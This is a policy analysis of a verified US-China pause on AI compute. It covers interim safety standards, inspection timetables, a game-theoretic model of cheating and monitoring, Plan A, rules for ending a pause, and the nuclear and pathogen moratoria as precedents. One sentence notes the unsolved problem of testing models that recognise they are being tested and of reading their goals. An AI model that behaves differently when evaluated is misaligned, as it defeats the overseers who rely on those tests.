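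Rules on incident reporting, evaluator access, record-keeping and stopping could be ready within the first year, because companies already follow versions of them and the EU code supplies tested wording. Most of the security rules could be ready too. RAND has described five levels of protection for a model's weights, the highest meant to withstand the best efforts of the most capable states. RAND thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach that level, so a standard could require it long before any developer met it.

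Drafters could also define containment levels modelled on Asilomar's. At the lowest level, a company could train a small model under its ordinary security. A larger model would need guarded rooms, tested isolation and outside evaluators. At the highest level, training would take place at a single site with no internet connection, and two people from different organisations would have to approve every copy of the model's weights. Until researchers had better evidence, the size of the training run would determine the level.

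Experts could agree fairly soon on some capability thresholds, such as a model breaking into defended networks without help or guiding an amateur through making a dangerous virus. They would argue much longer about how to score a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts. An interim standard could be cautious and treat any repeatable success as crossing the threshold.

Setting a maximum risk of catastrophe, designing tests that work even when a model recognises them, and reliably reading a model's goals all require scientific progress. More money and researchers make that progress more likely, but governments can't schedule it. Miailhe offers the ozone layer as an encouraging example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 defined terms and created a forum for comparing data, but set no binding limits on chemicals. Governments agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. But those limits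 followed the discovery of the ozone hole, which no government had planned and which scientists published within two months of the convention.

The Asilomar scientists dealt with their uncertainty by listing experiments that nobody should do yet. An AI standard could do the same. Training runs up to a fixed size could resume under the interim rules, while larger ones stayed prohibited until researchers had produced the missing tests. The developers with the most to gain from larger runs would then have a reason to pay for the research, but an equally strong reason to claim that it had succeeded. Reviewers would therefore need people who could check that claim themselves.

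## Fitting the work into 24 months

A small group of experts could write interim safety standards in about nine months, and 600 inspectors could count the chips in about six. Each estimate covers one job on its own, but inspectors cannot start counting until an agreement lets them in, and a licensing authority cannot judge an application until it has standards to apply.

### Two illustrative timetables

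The table compares a 24-month pause that governments have not prepared for with a 12-month pause that they have prepared for extensively. Month 0 is the day the US and Chinese governments order their data centres to shut down, and negative numbers are months before that. Lengths are in whole months, and the third column shows whether each is based on a precedent or an assumption.

| Job | Has to wait for | Length and basis | 24 months, unprepared | 12 months, prepared |
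|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim agreement with a right of entry | Nothing | 10 (precedent: Iran, 2013), or 3 if the text is ready (assumed) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 3 |
| Hiring and training inspectors | Nothing | 6 (precedent: missile inspectors, 1988) | 0 to 6 | −3 to 3 |
| First count of chips | Agreement, inspectors | 6 with 600 inspectors, 3 with 1,200 (assumed) | 10 to 16 | 3 to 6 |
| Explaining discrepancies | First count | 3 (assumed) | 16 to 19 | 6 to 9 |
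| Joint test of power meters and bandwidth limits | Nothing | 9 (precedent: nuclear test experiment, 1988) | 0 to 9 | −6 to 3 |
| Fitting equipment at sites that stay on | Agreement, joint test | 6, or 3 with twice the crews (assumed) | 10 to 16 | 3 to 6 |
| Learning which errors are normal | Equipment | 3 (assumed) | 16 to 19 | 6 to 9 |
| Licensing law and rules | Nothing | 9 (precedents: airport screening law, 2001; chemical plant rule, 2007) | 0 to 9 | −3 to 6 |
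| Interim safety standards | Nothing | 9 to write (precedent: EU code) and 2 to appoint the experts (assumed) | 0 to 11 | −5 to 6 |
| First licence decision | Rules, interim standards | 3 (assumed) | 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 |
| Trial training run | All the jobs above | 3 (assumed) | 19 to 22 | 9 to 12 |
| Detailed safety standards | Interim standards | 16 (precedent: recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976) | 11 to 27 | 6 to 22 |

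In the trial run, a licensed developer trains a medium-sized model under full monitoring. Both governments can then see whether the arrangement works before they allow anything larger.

Five of the jobs can start on the first day, including the joint test. The 1988 experiment had its own agreement, so engineers need not wait for a general right of entry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, expects a deal between the two countries to involve this kind of parallel work. In interview highlights published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compared it to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, rather than parting ways after signing one treaty.

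In the unprepared version, the right of entry comes in month 10, and both the count and the fitting of equipment must wait for it. Each then takes nine months, including time to explain discrepancies in the count and learn the equipment's normal errors. The trial run starts in month 19 and ends in month 22, leaving two months to spare. The first licence decision comes in month 14, so licensing could slip by five months without delaying anything else.

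Agreeing on the treaty text in advance would end the trial run only one month sooner, in month 21, because other jobs would still delay it. The right of entry would come in month 3, but the inspectors would not be trained until month 6, and engineers would have to wait until month 9 for the results of the joint test. If the governments had also finished the joint test before the pause, the trial run would end in month 18 and no sooner, because the count could not start until the inspectors were trained in month 6.

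An unprepared 12-month pause would end two months after inspectors first entered a data centre. If all 600 inspectors went to the large sites first, they could cover about 330 of the 400 assumed earlier. The interim standards would be a month old, and no developer would have a licence.

The prepared version just fits into 12 months, but only if work on the joint test starts six months before the pause and work on the treaty text starts at least eight months before it, judging by the Iran talks. The whole effort, from the first talks to the end of the trial run, takes about 20 months, compared with 22 in the unprepared version. Preparation saves little time overall, but it moves much of the work to a period when the chips are still running and delay does far less harm.

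The detailed safety standards arrive late in both versions. Biologists resumed most of their work under interim rules in 1975, and AI developers would have to do the same unless governments extended the pause.

### The chance that every job is on time

Suppose that a pause needs five things to succeed (the legal terms, the count, the technical checks, the licences and the standards), and that each has an 80 percent chance of being ready on time. If the chances are independent, all five are on time with a probability of:

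0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

Each job looks likely to succeed, but the whole plan fails two times out of three. The plan would have an 80 percent chance of being finished only if each job had an almost 96 percent chance of success.

The jobs are not really independent, though. Strong backing from both leaders would speed up all five, and a trade war or a crisis over Taiwan would delay all five. Imagine that the leaders' backing holds in 70 percent of cases, and each job then has a 95 percent chance of being on time. In the other 30 percent the backing fades and each job's chance drops to 45 percent. Every job still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five are on time rises:

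0.7 × 0.95^5 + 0.3 × 0.45^5 ≈ 0.55

If the same causes determined whether each job finished on time, all five would be on time or late together, and the chance of finishing all five on time would be 80 percent. Shared causes therefore raise the chance of both complete success and complete failure. In the example, all five jobs are late in about 1.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.03 percent if they were independent.

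Competition for staff has the opposite effect. The few hundred people who understand both AI hardware and security would be useful for the count, the technical checks and the standards. If there were only enough of them for four of the five jobs, one would always be late, even though each job could still have an 80 percent chance of finishing on time.

Governments can improve the odds by reducing the number of measures that must be ready on time. They could allow only small training runs at the end of the pause, under a fixed limit that requires no individual licences or detailed standards. Only the legal terms, the count and the technical checks would then have to be on time. If each has an independent 80 percent chance, the probability that all three are on time is 0.8^3, or about 51 percent.

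### How long rivals would keep to the agreement

Even if the work stayed on schedule, one government might decide partway through that cheating had become worthwhile. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the incentive to cheat changes during a pause. He imagines two countries, an AI leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their models, but one of them may secretly continue.

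The follower can advance through its own research or through diffusion, which is learning from the leader's discoveries. With Gan's numbers, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the follower gets closer because there is less left to copy. A follower that starts six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

The leader has to detect the cheating and restart its own programme within those 12 months. The response window is the time it has for detection, which equals the catch-up time minus the time a restart takes. Gan's main example sets the restart time at zero.

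| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's value |
|---|---|---|
| C | What a country gains if both pause | 2.5 |
| T | What it gains by advancing secretly if the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| R | What it gains if both race | 1.0 |
| S | What it gains if it waits while the other advances | 0.6 |
| m | Monitoring intensity, the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheater | Chosen by the two countries |
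| w | Response window in months | 12 at the start |
| η | Cost to each country of one unit of m | 27 |
| ξ | Temptation to cheat, ln((T − R)/(C − R)) | 0.383 |

A cheater that is caught within the window gets R, because the other country restarts and both race. If it escapes detection, it gets T. Since exposure comes at random times, the chance of escaping for w months is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if cooperation is worth at least as much as this gamble:

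C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × T

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters a cheater:

m ≥ ξ/w

Each country pays ηm for the monitoring. It will not pay more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing, which sets an upper limit:

m ≤ (C − R)/η = 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056

Some level of monitoring meets both conditions only if ξ/w is no greater than (C − R)/η. The response window w must therefore be at least ξη/(C − R), which Gan calls the critical window. With his numbers, this is 6.89 months.

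Gan lets each country's stock of compute double every six months during the pause. Neither country's models improve, so the visible gap between them stays the same. But the later a follower starts cheating, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Most that both would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
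| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

Cooperation is supportable through month 18.9, when catch-up time falls below the critical window of 6.89 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter a cheater would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation supportable to month 31.8. Doubling it lengthens the critical window to nearly 14 months, which rules out cooperation from the first day.

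The last supportable date also comes earlier if the leader is slow to restart. It moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two.

In the unprepared timetable, the trial run ends in month 22, three months after cooperation stops being worthwhile in Gan's main example. The equipment that could make monitoring cheaper is not fully in place until month 16. With the same numbers, a prepared 12-month pause would end before cooperation stops being worthwhile.

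### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. He writes that no evidence guides the values he put on survival and on control over AI. Fairly small changes to the assumptions can alter the result. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the basic monitoring cost.

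In the model, monitoring can also deter cheating while being unlikely to catch it in time. At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that deters the follower would have only a 32 percent chance of catching it in time if it cheated anyway. Few security officials would accept the remaining 68 percent chance that the cheating succeeds. To cut that chance to 10 percent, the countries would need m to be at least ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, which is more than three times the level they would pay for.

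Gan's argument also depends on the leader being willing to restart. He tried the catastrophe risks implied by an AI Futures Project scenario, in which a race that begins at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A rational leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research slowly makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after about six months. With these risks, cooperation can be supported only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

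### What changes if compute is cut and held down

Catch-up time shrinks in Gan's model because compute keeps growing, whereas a compute pause would cut compute and hold it down. If the stock of chips stayed constant and research methods did not improve, catch-up time would stay at 12 months. The critical window would still be 6.89 months, so the leader could take about five months to restart, even late in the pause.

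A deep cut to the follower's compute would lengthen the catch-up time. In Gan's equations, the speed of a country's own research rises with the square root of its compute, so a tenth of the compute gives about 32 percent of the speed. His simpler formula, which leaves out acceleration, gives a catch-up time of about 20 months after a 90 percent cut and about 28 months after a 99 percent cut. These estimates assume the follower cannot use more chips than the cut leaves it.

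That assumption holds only while the other chips stay off. A government that openly broke the agreement could cut the seals and have the chips running again within days. If factories had kept making chips and storing them, it would have more compute than before the pause. At Gan's growth rate, its stock would be 16 times larger after two years. Governments would therefore have to stop or sharply limit AI chip production as well as switch off existing chips.

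Inspectors would at least notice broken seals almost at once, so the other government could start its own chips the same week, without months of searching for evidence. The need to restart quickly conflicts with the earlier idea of sending chips from small sites to central warehouses, because putting those chips back into working data centres could take months.

Better training methods would also keep the clock running, though more slowly, because a follower that needed less compute would catch up sooner.

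The cut also raises the cost of pausing, which makes the agreement harder to sustain. Gan sets this cost at 0.2 for each country, assuming a pause that stops only work on better models. If losing most AI services raised it to 0.5, C would fall to 2.2 and the critical window would rise to nearly 14 months. A catch-up time of 20 months would still be enough. At a cost of 0.8, the critical window would be about 27 months, and the agreement would fail after a 90 percent cut. Governments would be more likely to keep a pause going if they saved the remaining 1 to 10 percent of compute for the services people would miss most.

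### What governments could prepare beforehand

Cheaper monitoring is one of the most useful things governments could bring into a pause, since halving its cost adds almost 13 months to Gan's main example. Harack and colleagues argue that research and policy work done now can make later verification agreements cheaper and reduce the security worries those agreements raise.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress (IFP) and colleagues, proposes a programme of preparation for the US government. Its recommendations include faster development of technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. They also include improving the government's ability to understand and respond to automated AI research, which the paper calls state capacity.

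They are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, and do not propose a cut in compute. If AI research became dangerous, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. But power meters, network taps and officials who can test a model would be useful for either a compute cut or a shift of resources.

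Fist and Khan chose measures that would be worth having even if the dangers turned out to be small. They also wanted to avoid creating a regulator that could easily be misused. Verification research easily meets both criteria. A licensing authority with the power to stop any large training run might not meet the second, so Congress might prefer to have a licensing bill fully drafted but not passed before a pause.

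Company reporting could also start early. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and regularly send it a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. If the department already had these reports when a pause began, it would have a better idea of which companies to visit first and what to ask them.

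In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says he wants the government to recruit AI experts and tell its intelligence agencies that finding chips is a priority. He estimates that developing and making the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would then add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. He also thinks a government could get companies to start work on the equipment just by saying that it might one day require it.

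Construction rules could have a large effect because most AI chips are new. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, three quarters of it would be less than a year old. A rule requiring monitoring equipment in new data centres would therefore cover three quarters of compute if passed a year before a pause, and about 94 percent if passed two years before, with no need to refit old buildings. These shares would be smaller if compute grew more slowly.

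### The sequence in Plan A

AI Futures Project published the most detailed plan for a joint slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries behave as they plausibly would. The two powers make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries first declare their compute, and the whole world stops new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint system in which companies publish their research methods and each government can see what the other's developers are doing. A compute pause would follow much the same order, except that Plan A lets existing data centres keep serving customers.

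Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the writing for Plan A, describes its verification steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them to sites that both can inspect. AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent would be far less than the 10 percent still running after a 90 percent cut, but more than the 1 percent still running after a 99 percent cut.

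Alexander reports that the monitoring technology would be ready in one to two years. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a crash programme could get new, monitored data centres working in six to 18 months, and later in the interview said six months to a year. Alexander and Kokotajlo both want the plan to succeed, and the pilots of 2026 cover only a few racks of chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated two to three years for a secure processor beside each chip, though Plan A may not need one.

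Kokotajlo said governments could start the plan without waiting for this technology, by sending people to every data centre to check by hand that the chips were "cold and off". They would then build the monitored data centres while the old ones stood idle. He considers this workable but very costly, because the chips would earn nothing in the meantime. His emergency version of Plan A is close to a compute pause, and he estimates it would last six to 18 months.

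Plan A's authors acknowledge that the plan would become riskier, slower and more expensive if the research took longer than expected. They would still go ahead because they think the alternatives are worse. They put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make compute visible but gives no procedure for making decisions. A compute pause could easily have the same problem. Engineers can develop meters without settling any political question, so by month 19 the two governments might know exactly what every chip was doing and still disagree about what to allow.

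Plan A also lets the world's compute keep growing, so a race that restarted after the deal collapsed would be faster than before. Tom Davidson, another critic, compared the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. The plan calls for new data centres to be built where a rival could destroy them without starting a war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. In *Additional research for Plan A*, AI Futures Project suggests a version that would mainly limit compute instead of algorithms, and says that it would be easier to enforce. A compute pause would also be easier to enforce, as long as governments control the production of new chips too.

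### Whether preparation has to come first

The case for starting a pause before the tools are ready is based on political will. One reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* argued that a deal will become more feasible as AI has larger effects on the world, because governments will be more willing to take unprecedented steps. Governments have often paid for large new agencies only after a shock or a signed treaty, as the United States did with its airport screeners and missile inspectors.

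A pause would also free up tens of thousands of chips for testing network taps and recomputation, and many data-centre engineers would have time to help. It would give both governments an urgent reason to settle arguments that could otherwise go on for years.

But in the same reply, the author warned that waiting for political will might mean acting too late, and so wanted to start as early as possible. Secret projects are much more dangerous once AI systems can do most of the research, because a few hidden chips can then achieve more.

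Extra money also speeds up some jobs much more than others. It can double the number of inspectors, but Chinese engineers would probably still need several months to test an American meter themselves before they trusted it. If they test it during a pause, nine tenths of the world's AI chips may sit idle until the result is known. Running the same test a year earlier, before the pause, would need only one data centre in each country.

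Preparation could also influence what governments do in a crisis. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, when the advantage goes to whoever has a plausible plan ready. A government might respond to an AI disaster by racing harder if it had no way to verify that its rival had paused.

The argument for preparing before a pause is therefore the stronger one for nearly all the technical work, the draft treaty and the interim standards. The exception is the right to enter another country's data centres, which neither government is likely to grant until it has decided to pause. The joint test would probably be the most valuable job to do early. It is slow, and it needs Chinese officials to take part before there is any deal. A US government that opposes a slowdown could still agree to the test as a trial of equipment, since it would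 commit neither side to a pause.

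## Ending or extending the pause

Before a pause begins, governments would have to agree on how it will end, because the rule for ending it affects how everyone behaves during it. In the unprepared timetable, the trial training run finishes in month 22, so a three-month delay in the count or the monitoring equipment would push the work past the end of a 24-month pause. The agreement could let the pause expire anyway, continue it until the work is done, put the question to a vote, or return compute in stages.

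### What each rule rewards

A fixed end date is easy to explain and gives officials a deadline. But it lets opponents win by delay. A developer that dislikes the licensing rules could fight them in court until month 24 and then train without a licence.

Cheating also becomes harder to deter as a known end date approaches. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who think a pause could last a decade or more, argue in Mint that governments are playing a repeated game, in which later losses may outweigh a quick gain from cheating if the agreement breaks down. This deters cheating only while the remaining cooperation is worth more than the gain. Suppose that secret training is worth as much to a country as six months of cooperation, and that the pause collapses once the cheating is discovered. If everyone knows the pause will end after month 24, the country stands to gain more than it loses by cheating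 after month 18.

Renewable terms can change this. If the pause runs for 12 months at a time and each renewal has an 80 percent chance, a country on the last day of a term can still expect this many more terms on average:

0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4

Cooperation would last 48 months on average, far longer than the six months a party would gain by cheating. If each renewal has only a 20 percent chance, the average falls to three months and the party gains more by cheating.

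Developers can also prepare for a restart during the pause. AI Futures Project warns that companies allowed to run only existing models might use them to generate training data for use after the pause, which could make progress unusually fast once it ends.

If the pause ends only when set conditions are met, no one gains by waiting for it to expire. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed such a rule for developers. When a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and other developers would pause related work. They would resume only after they had analysed the danger and taken adequate precautions. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. A model that reached a set level of capability could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties.

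Whoever judges whether the conditions are met may have an interest in the answer. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary from Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. A government that was behind in AI would have the opposite bias and could keep finding reasons why its rival had not yet qualified.

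If the pause is renewed by vote, the most important rule is what happens when the two governments disagree. If the pause lapses unless both vote to continue, either can end it alone. If it continues unless both vote to stop, the country that is behind can keep the leading country paused for years. Lapsing by default is easier to accept and requires officials to show progress before each vote, though a government that wants the pause to fail can still wait for it to lapse.

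Under a staged return, owners get some of their chips back as soon as inspectors finish a defined part of the job. Owners lose money every day their chips sit idle, so they would have a reason to help the inspectors and to press their own government to do the same.

### A staged return in two countries

In this example, country A has 4 million AI chips and country B has 1 million. The agreement lets each country's compute rise from 10 to 25 to 50 percent of its former level. Chips count as monitored if they are under seal or running at a site with working meters and network taps. The months come from the unprepared timetable, and the last column assumes that every chip the inspectors have not accounted for is secretly running.

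| Compute allowed | Chips accounted for | Licences | Earliest month | Hidden share of compute in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 percent located | None for training | 0 | Up to 50 percent |
| 25 percent | 95 percent monitored | Every large site that is running has one | 19 | Up to 17 percent |
| 50 percent | 98 percent monitored | A licensed trial run has ended without a serious incident | 22 | Up to 4 percent |

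In month 19, country A has 96 percent of its chips under monitoring and qualifies for the second stage. Country B has only 88 percent. Sales records show that 120,000 of its chips are missing, and B says it scrapped most of them years ago without keeping the paperwork.

If the agreement makes both countries wait, A stays at 400,000 running chips because of B's poor records. B loses less by waiting, since it has fewer chips to switch back on. If B is behind in AI, it may even prefer that A keep running only a tenth of its chips, so B has little reason to search for the missing chips.

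If each country advances on its own, A goes up to a million running chips while B stays at 100,000, and A's advantage grows from 4:1 to 10:1. B has a strong reason to finish its count, but also a reason to leave the agreement, particularly if it really did scrap the chips.

A third rule would separate the commercial reward from the military one. A could use its extra 600,000 chips to run approved existing models, but neither country could resume frontier training until B qualified. B would get 90 days to account for its chips, then a panel neither side controlled would decide whether to treat them as scrapped or hidden. If the panel found them hidden, A could resume training. This rule seems the best of the three, though it works only if inspectors can tell running a model from training one. AI Futures Project similarly suggests that the United States, acting alone, could match Chinese restrictions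 with its own and relax them if China sped up.

The later stages need better checks than the earlier ones, even though the share of hidden chips is falling. At 10 percent, a power meter with an error of 5 percent of full load could miss 20,000 of A's running chips. At 50 percent it could miss 100,000, about as many as OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-6 Astra. Bandwidth limits would make it hard to join those chips into one training run, so inspectors should keep the limits when the compute comes back.

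Allowing more capable models also shortens the time a violator needs to reach a dangerous capability, which leaves its rivals less time to respond. *AI Breakout Time* points out that each new model speeds up the development of the next, so the last fifth of the way to that capability goes faster than the fifth before it. Each stage should therefore allow an automatic return to the previous one.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

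The United States offered to suspend nuclear testing temporarily before it did so. Eisenhower (1957), in *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*, proposed a suspension of up to two years as part of a wider disarmament deal. On 22 August 1958 he made a simpler offer to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States might then extend the halt a year at a time.

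The terms for extending the nuclear test moratorium were strict. The U.S. State Department's *Draft Presidential Statement* required a yearly finding of satisfactory progress, but the version Eisenhower announced required an agreed inspection system to be installed and working. Diplomats had not yet negotiated that system, so they had almost no chance of meeting the condition within a year.

Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the Soviet Union kept testing for the first few days. Eisenhower (1958) disclosed these tests on 7 November in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. He said they freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but he continued the US halt anyway, and the Soviet tests stopped.

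The talks then stalled over verification. American and Soviet experts had agreed on a monitoring system in August 1958, but they had judged its ability to detect underground tests largely from a single explosion, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* from December 1959. New American tests in October 1958 suggested that small underground explosions would be harder to identify than the experts had thought. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a phased ban that would begin with atmospheric tests and widen as both sides gained confidence in the control system. Khrushchev turned it down.

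Eisenhower moved the end date of the testing halt from October to 31 December 1959. Time's *The Atom* reported that the public had hardly debated the halt for a year, until New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, called for new tests around its first anniversary. In December the weapons physicist Harold Brown advised that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing, according to a document list in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Eisenhower let the halt expire. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* declared the country free to test but promised to announce any resumption first.

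Neither superpower tested for another 20 months, though no agreement bound them and there were no inspectors. On 30 August 1961, with the Geneva talks still open, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. The United States responded with a small underground test within two weeks. That October, the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever tested. The United States did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

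The nuclear testing halt lasted 34 months instead of the planned 12. It continued past its end date because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted to be the first to test, and it collapsed when the Soviet Union decided to resume. The Soviet Union had prepared a long series of tests while the United States was still waiting. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by requiring 90 days' notice of withdrawal and keeping inspectors and seals in place until the notice period ends.

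### The pathogen research pauses of 2014 and 2025

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading between mammals through the air. Earlier that year American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and had found forgotten vials of smallpox. The pause affected about 20 projects funded by NIH, which later exempted about half of them.

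The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research, and the White House set no end date. An advisory board commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits and delivered its recommendations in May 2016. The White House published guidance in January 2017. On 19 December 2017, the health department issued its review framework and NIH lifted the pause, 38 months after it began.

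The condition worked in the sense that funding did not resume until a review procedure existed. But officials had no deadline, and the government spent 19 months turning finished recommendations into rules. The review panel that followed the pathogen pause examined only a handful of projects in its first few years. That pause burdened a few laboratories with little political influence. A compute pause would idle chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so there would be far more pressure to finish the framework and to declare a weak one good enough.

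President Trump set both a condition for ending a funding pause and a deadline for meeting it. On 5 May 2025 he ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a broader category of work that makes pathogens more harmful, at least until the White House science office had written a new policy. He gave the office 120 days. NIH suspended dozens of studies that July, including some on tuberculosis. The office missed the 2 September deadline, and researchers were still waiting for the policy that autumn.

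The office that missed the date faced no consequences, while the continued suspension harmed the researchers. A pause agreement could give an authority a stronger reason to meet its deadline. For example, if the licensing office had not issued its rules by month 12, an interim text that the experts had already written could take effect automatically.

### Institutions that lapse and powers that last

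An emergency body can lapse once the fear that led to its creation fades. The American chemical plant programme described earlier only ever had temporary authority from Congress. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority expired within days. Inspectors could no longer enforce the security rules. The government had also been checking about 300 new names of plant workers a day against its terrorist watch list, and those checks stopped. A year later Congress had still not revived the programme.

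Emergency powers can also last for decades. President Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War. The fighting ended in 1953, but the emergency remained in force until 1978, and later presidents relied on it during the Vietnam War. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four emergencies were still in effect, giving the president access to about 470 special powers.

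An expiry clause does little when the person who holds the power can also renew it. In 1976, Congress tried to limit national emergencies with a law under which each one lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. The law also required Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months, but Congress held no vote on one until 2019.

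The two cases suggest applying expiry dates to only some parts of a pause. The order that keeps chips switched off should lapse after a year unless the legislature votes to extend it. The law should permanently authorize the chip register, the inspectors' right of entry and the incident reports, because governments will need them after the pause and keeping them too long would do much less harm than keeping the order too long. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even their own agreement opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does.

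Outside review is another safeguard. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training, but through a defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. Publishing the reasons for each decision and allowing appeals would not settle those disputes, but would make it harder to use a safety order against a political enemy.

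Enforcement could also require several parties to agree, as in Buterin's three-signature design. But any one of the three bodies in that design could prolong a pause indefinitely by refusing to sign. Drafters of a legal shutdown could reverse the rule, so that chips stay off only while at least two of three bodies reconfirm the order each month. Reopening would then be the default, and one captured or paralysed body could not keep the industry closed.

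### The dispute over one to two years

Most people who want a pause for safety reasons think two years is too short. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Scher and colleagues would wait as long as it takes to solve the problem, potentially decades. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion that governments should prohibit superintelligence indefinitely because no technical way to control it is in sight.

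A short pause also leaves the old chips in place. The ten-year "hardwired pause" would phase them out so that no one could use them in a new race. After two years, most of them would still work, and their owners would be impatient to use them.

The delay to dangerous AI can also be much shorter than the pause itself. Lifland's team estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. These are medians from one group's model, with wide ranges around them. A 90 percent cut in compute would slow research far more, but researchers would still find better methods during the cut, and some of the delay would disappear once the compute was restored.

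Amodei puts a higher value on a short delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He meant slower development, with researchers still working on ever better models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called an actual pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe, and nobody yet has evidence that could settle this.

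The argument for a short limit is that governments might agree to it. A country that leads in AI would find it easier to give up one year of its lead than ten. Companies commonly write off AI servers over five or six years, so a two-year shutdown would take up at most about 40 percent of a new chip's working life, while a ten-year shutdown would make all the existing chips worthless. Leaders can also promise a one-year pause on their own authority, whereas a ten-year pause would bind successors who may not share their fears.

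Earlier halts give this argument some support. Eisenhower offered one year, the interim nuclear deal with Iran was for six months, and the biologists of 1974 asked for a delay until a conference the following winter. All three halts lasted longer than first planned. Still, a short limit is not enough to win consent. According to Nautilus, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked AI developers in March 2023 to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and none of the leading companies did.

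An open-ended halt would also get harder to enforce. Buterin thinks holding back a technology can work for a while but not forever, because whoever finds the most deniable ways to cheat gets ahead. Miotti himself warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. He takes this as a reason to act soon, but it is also a reason to doubt that a ban could last for decades. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after month 18.9, though a deep cut in compute could extend that considerably.

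The two sides could still both support a first year of the pause. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and use the time to negotiate a longer slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. A 12-month pause that both governments could renew would allow this, and sceptics would have to commit only to the first term. When that term ended, supporters of a long halt would want the chips to stay off until someone had shown that restarting was safe, while those worried about China or about emergency powers would want them back on unless both governments voted to renew the pause.
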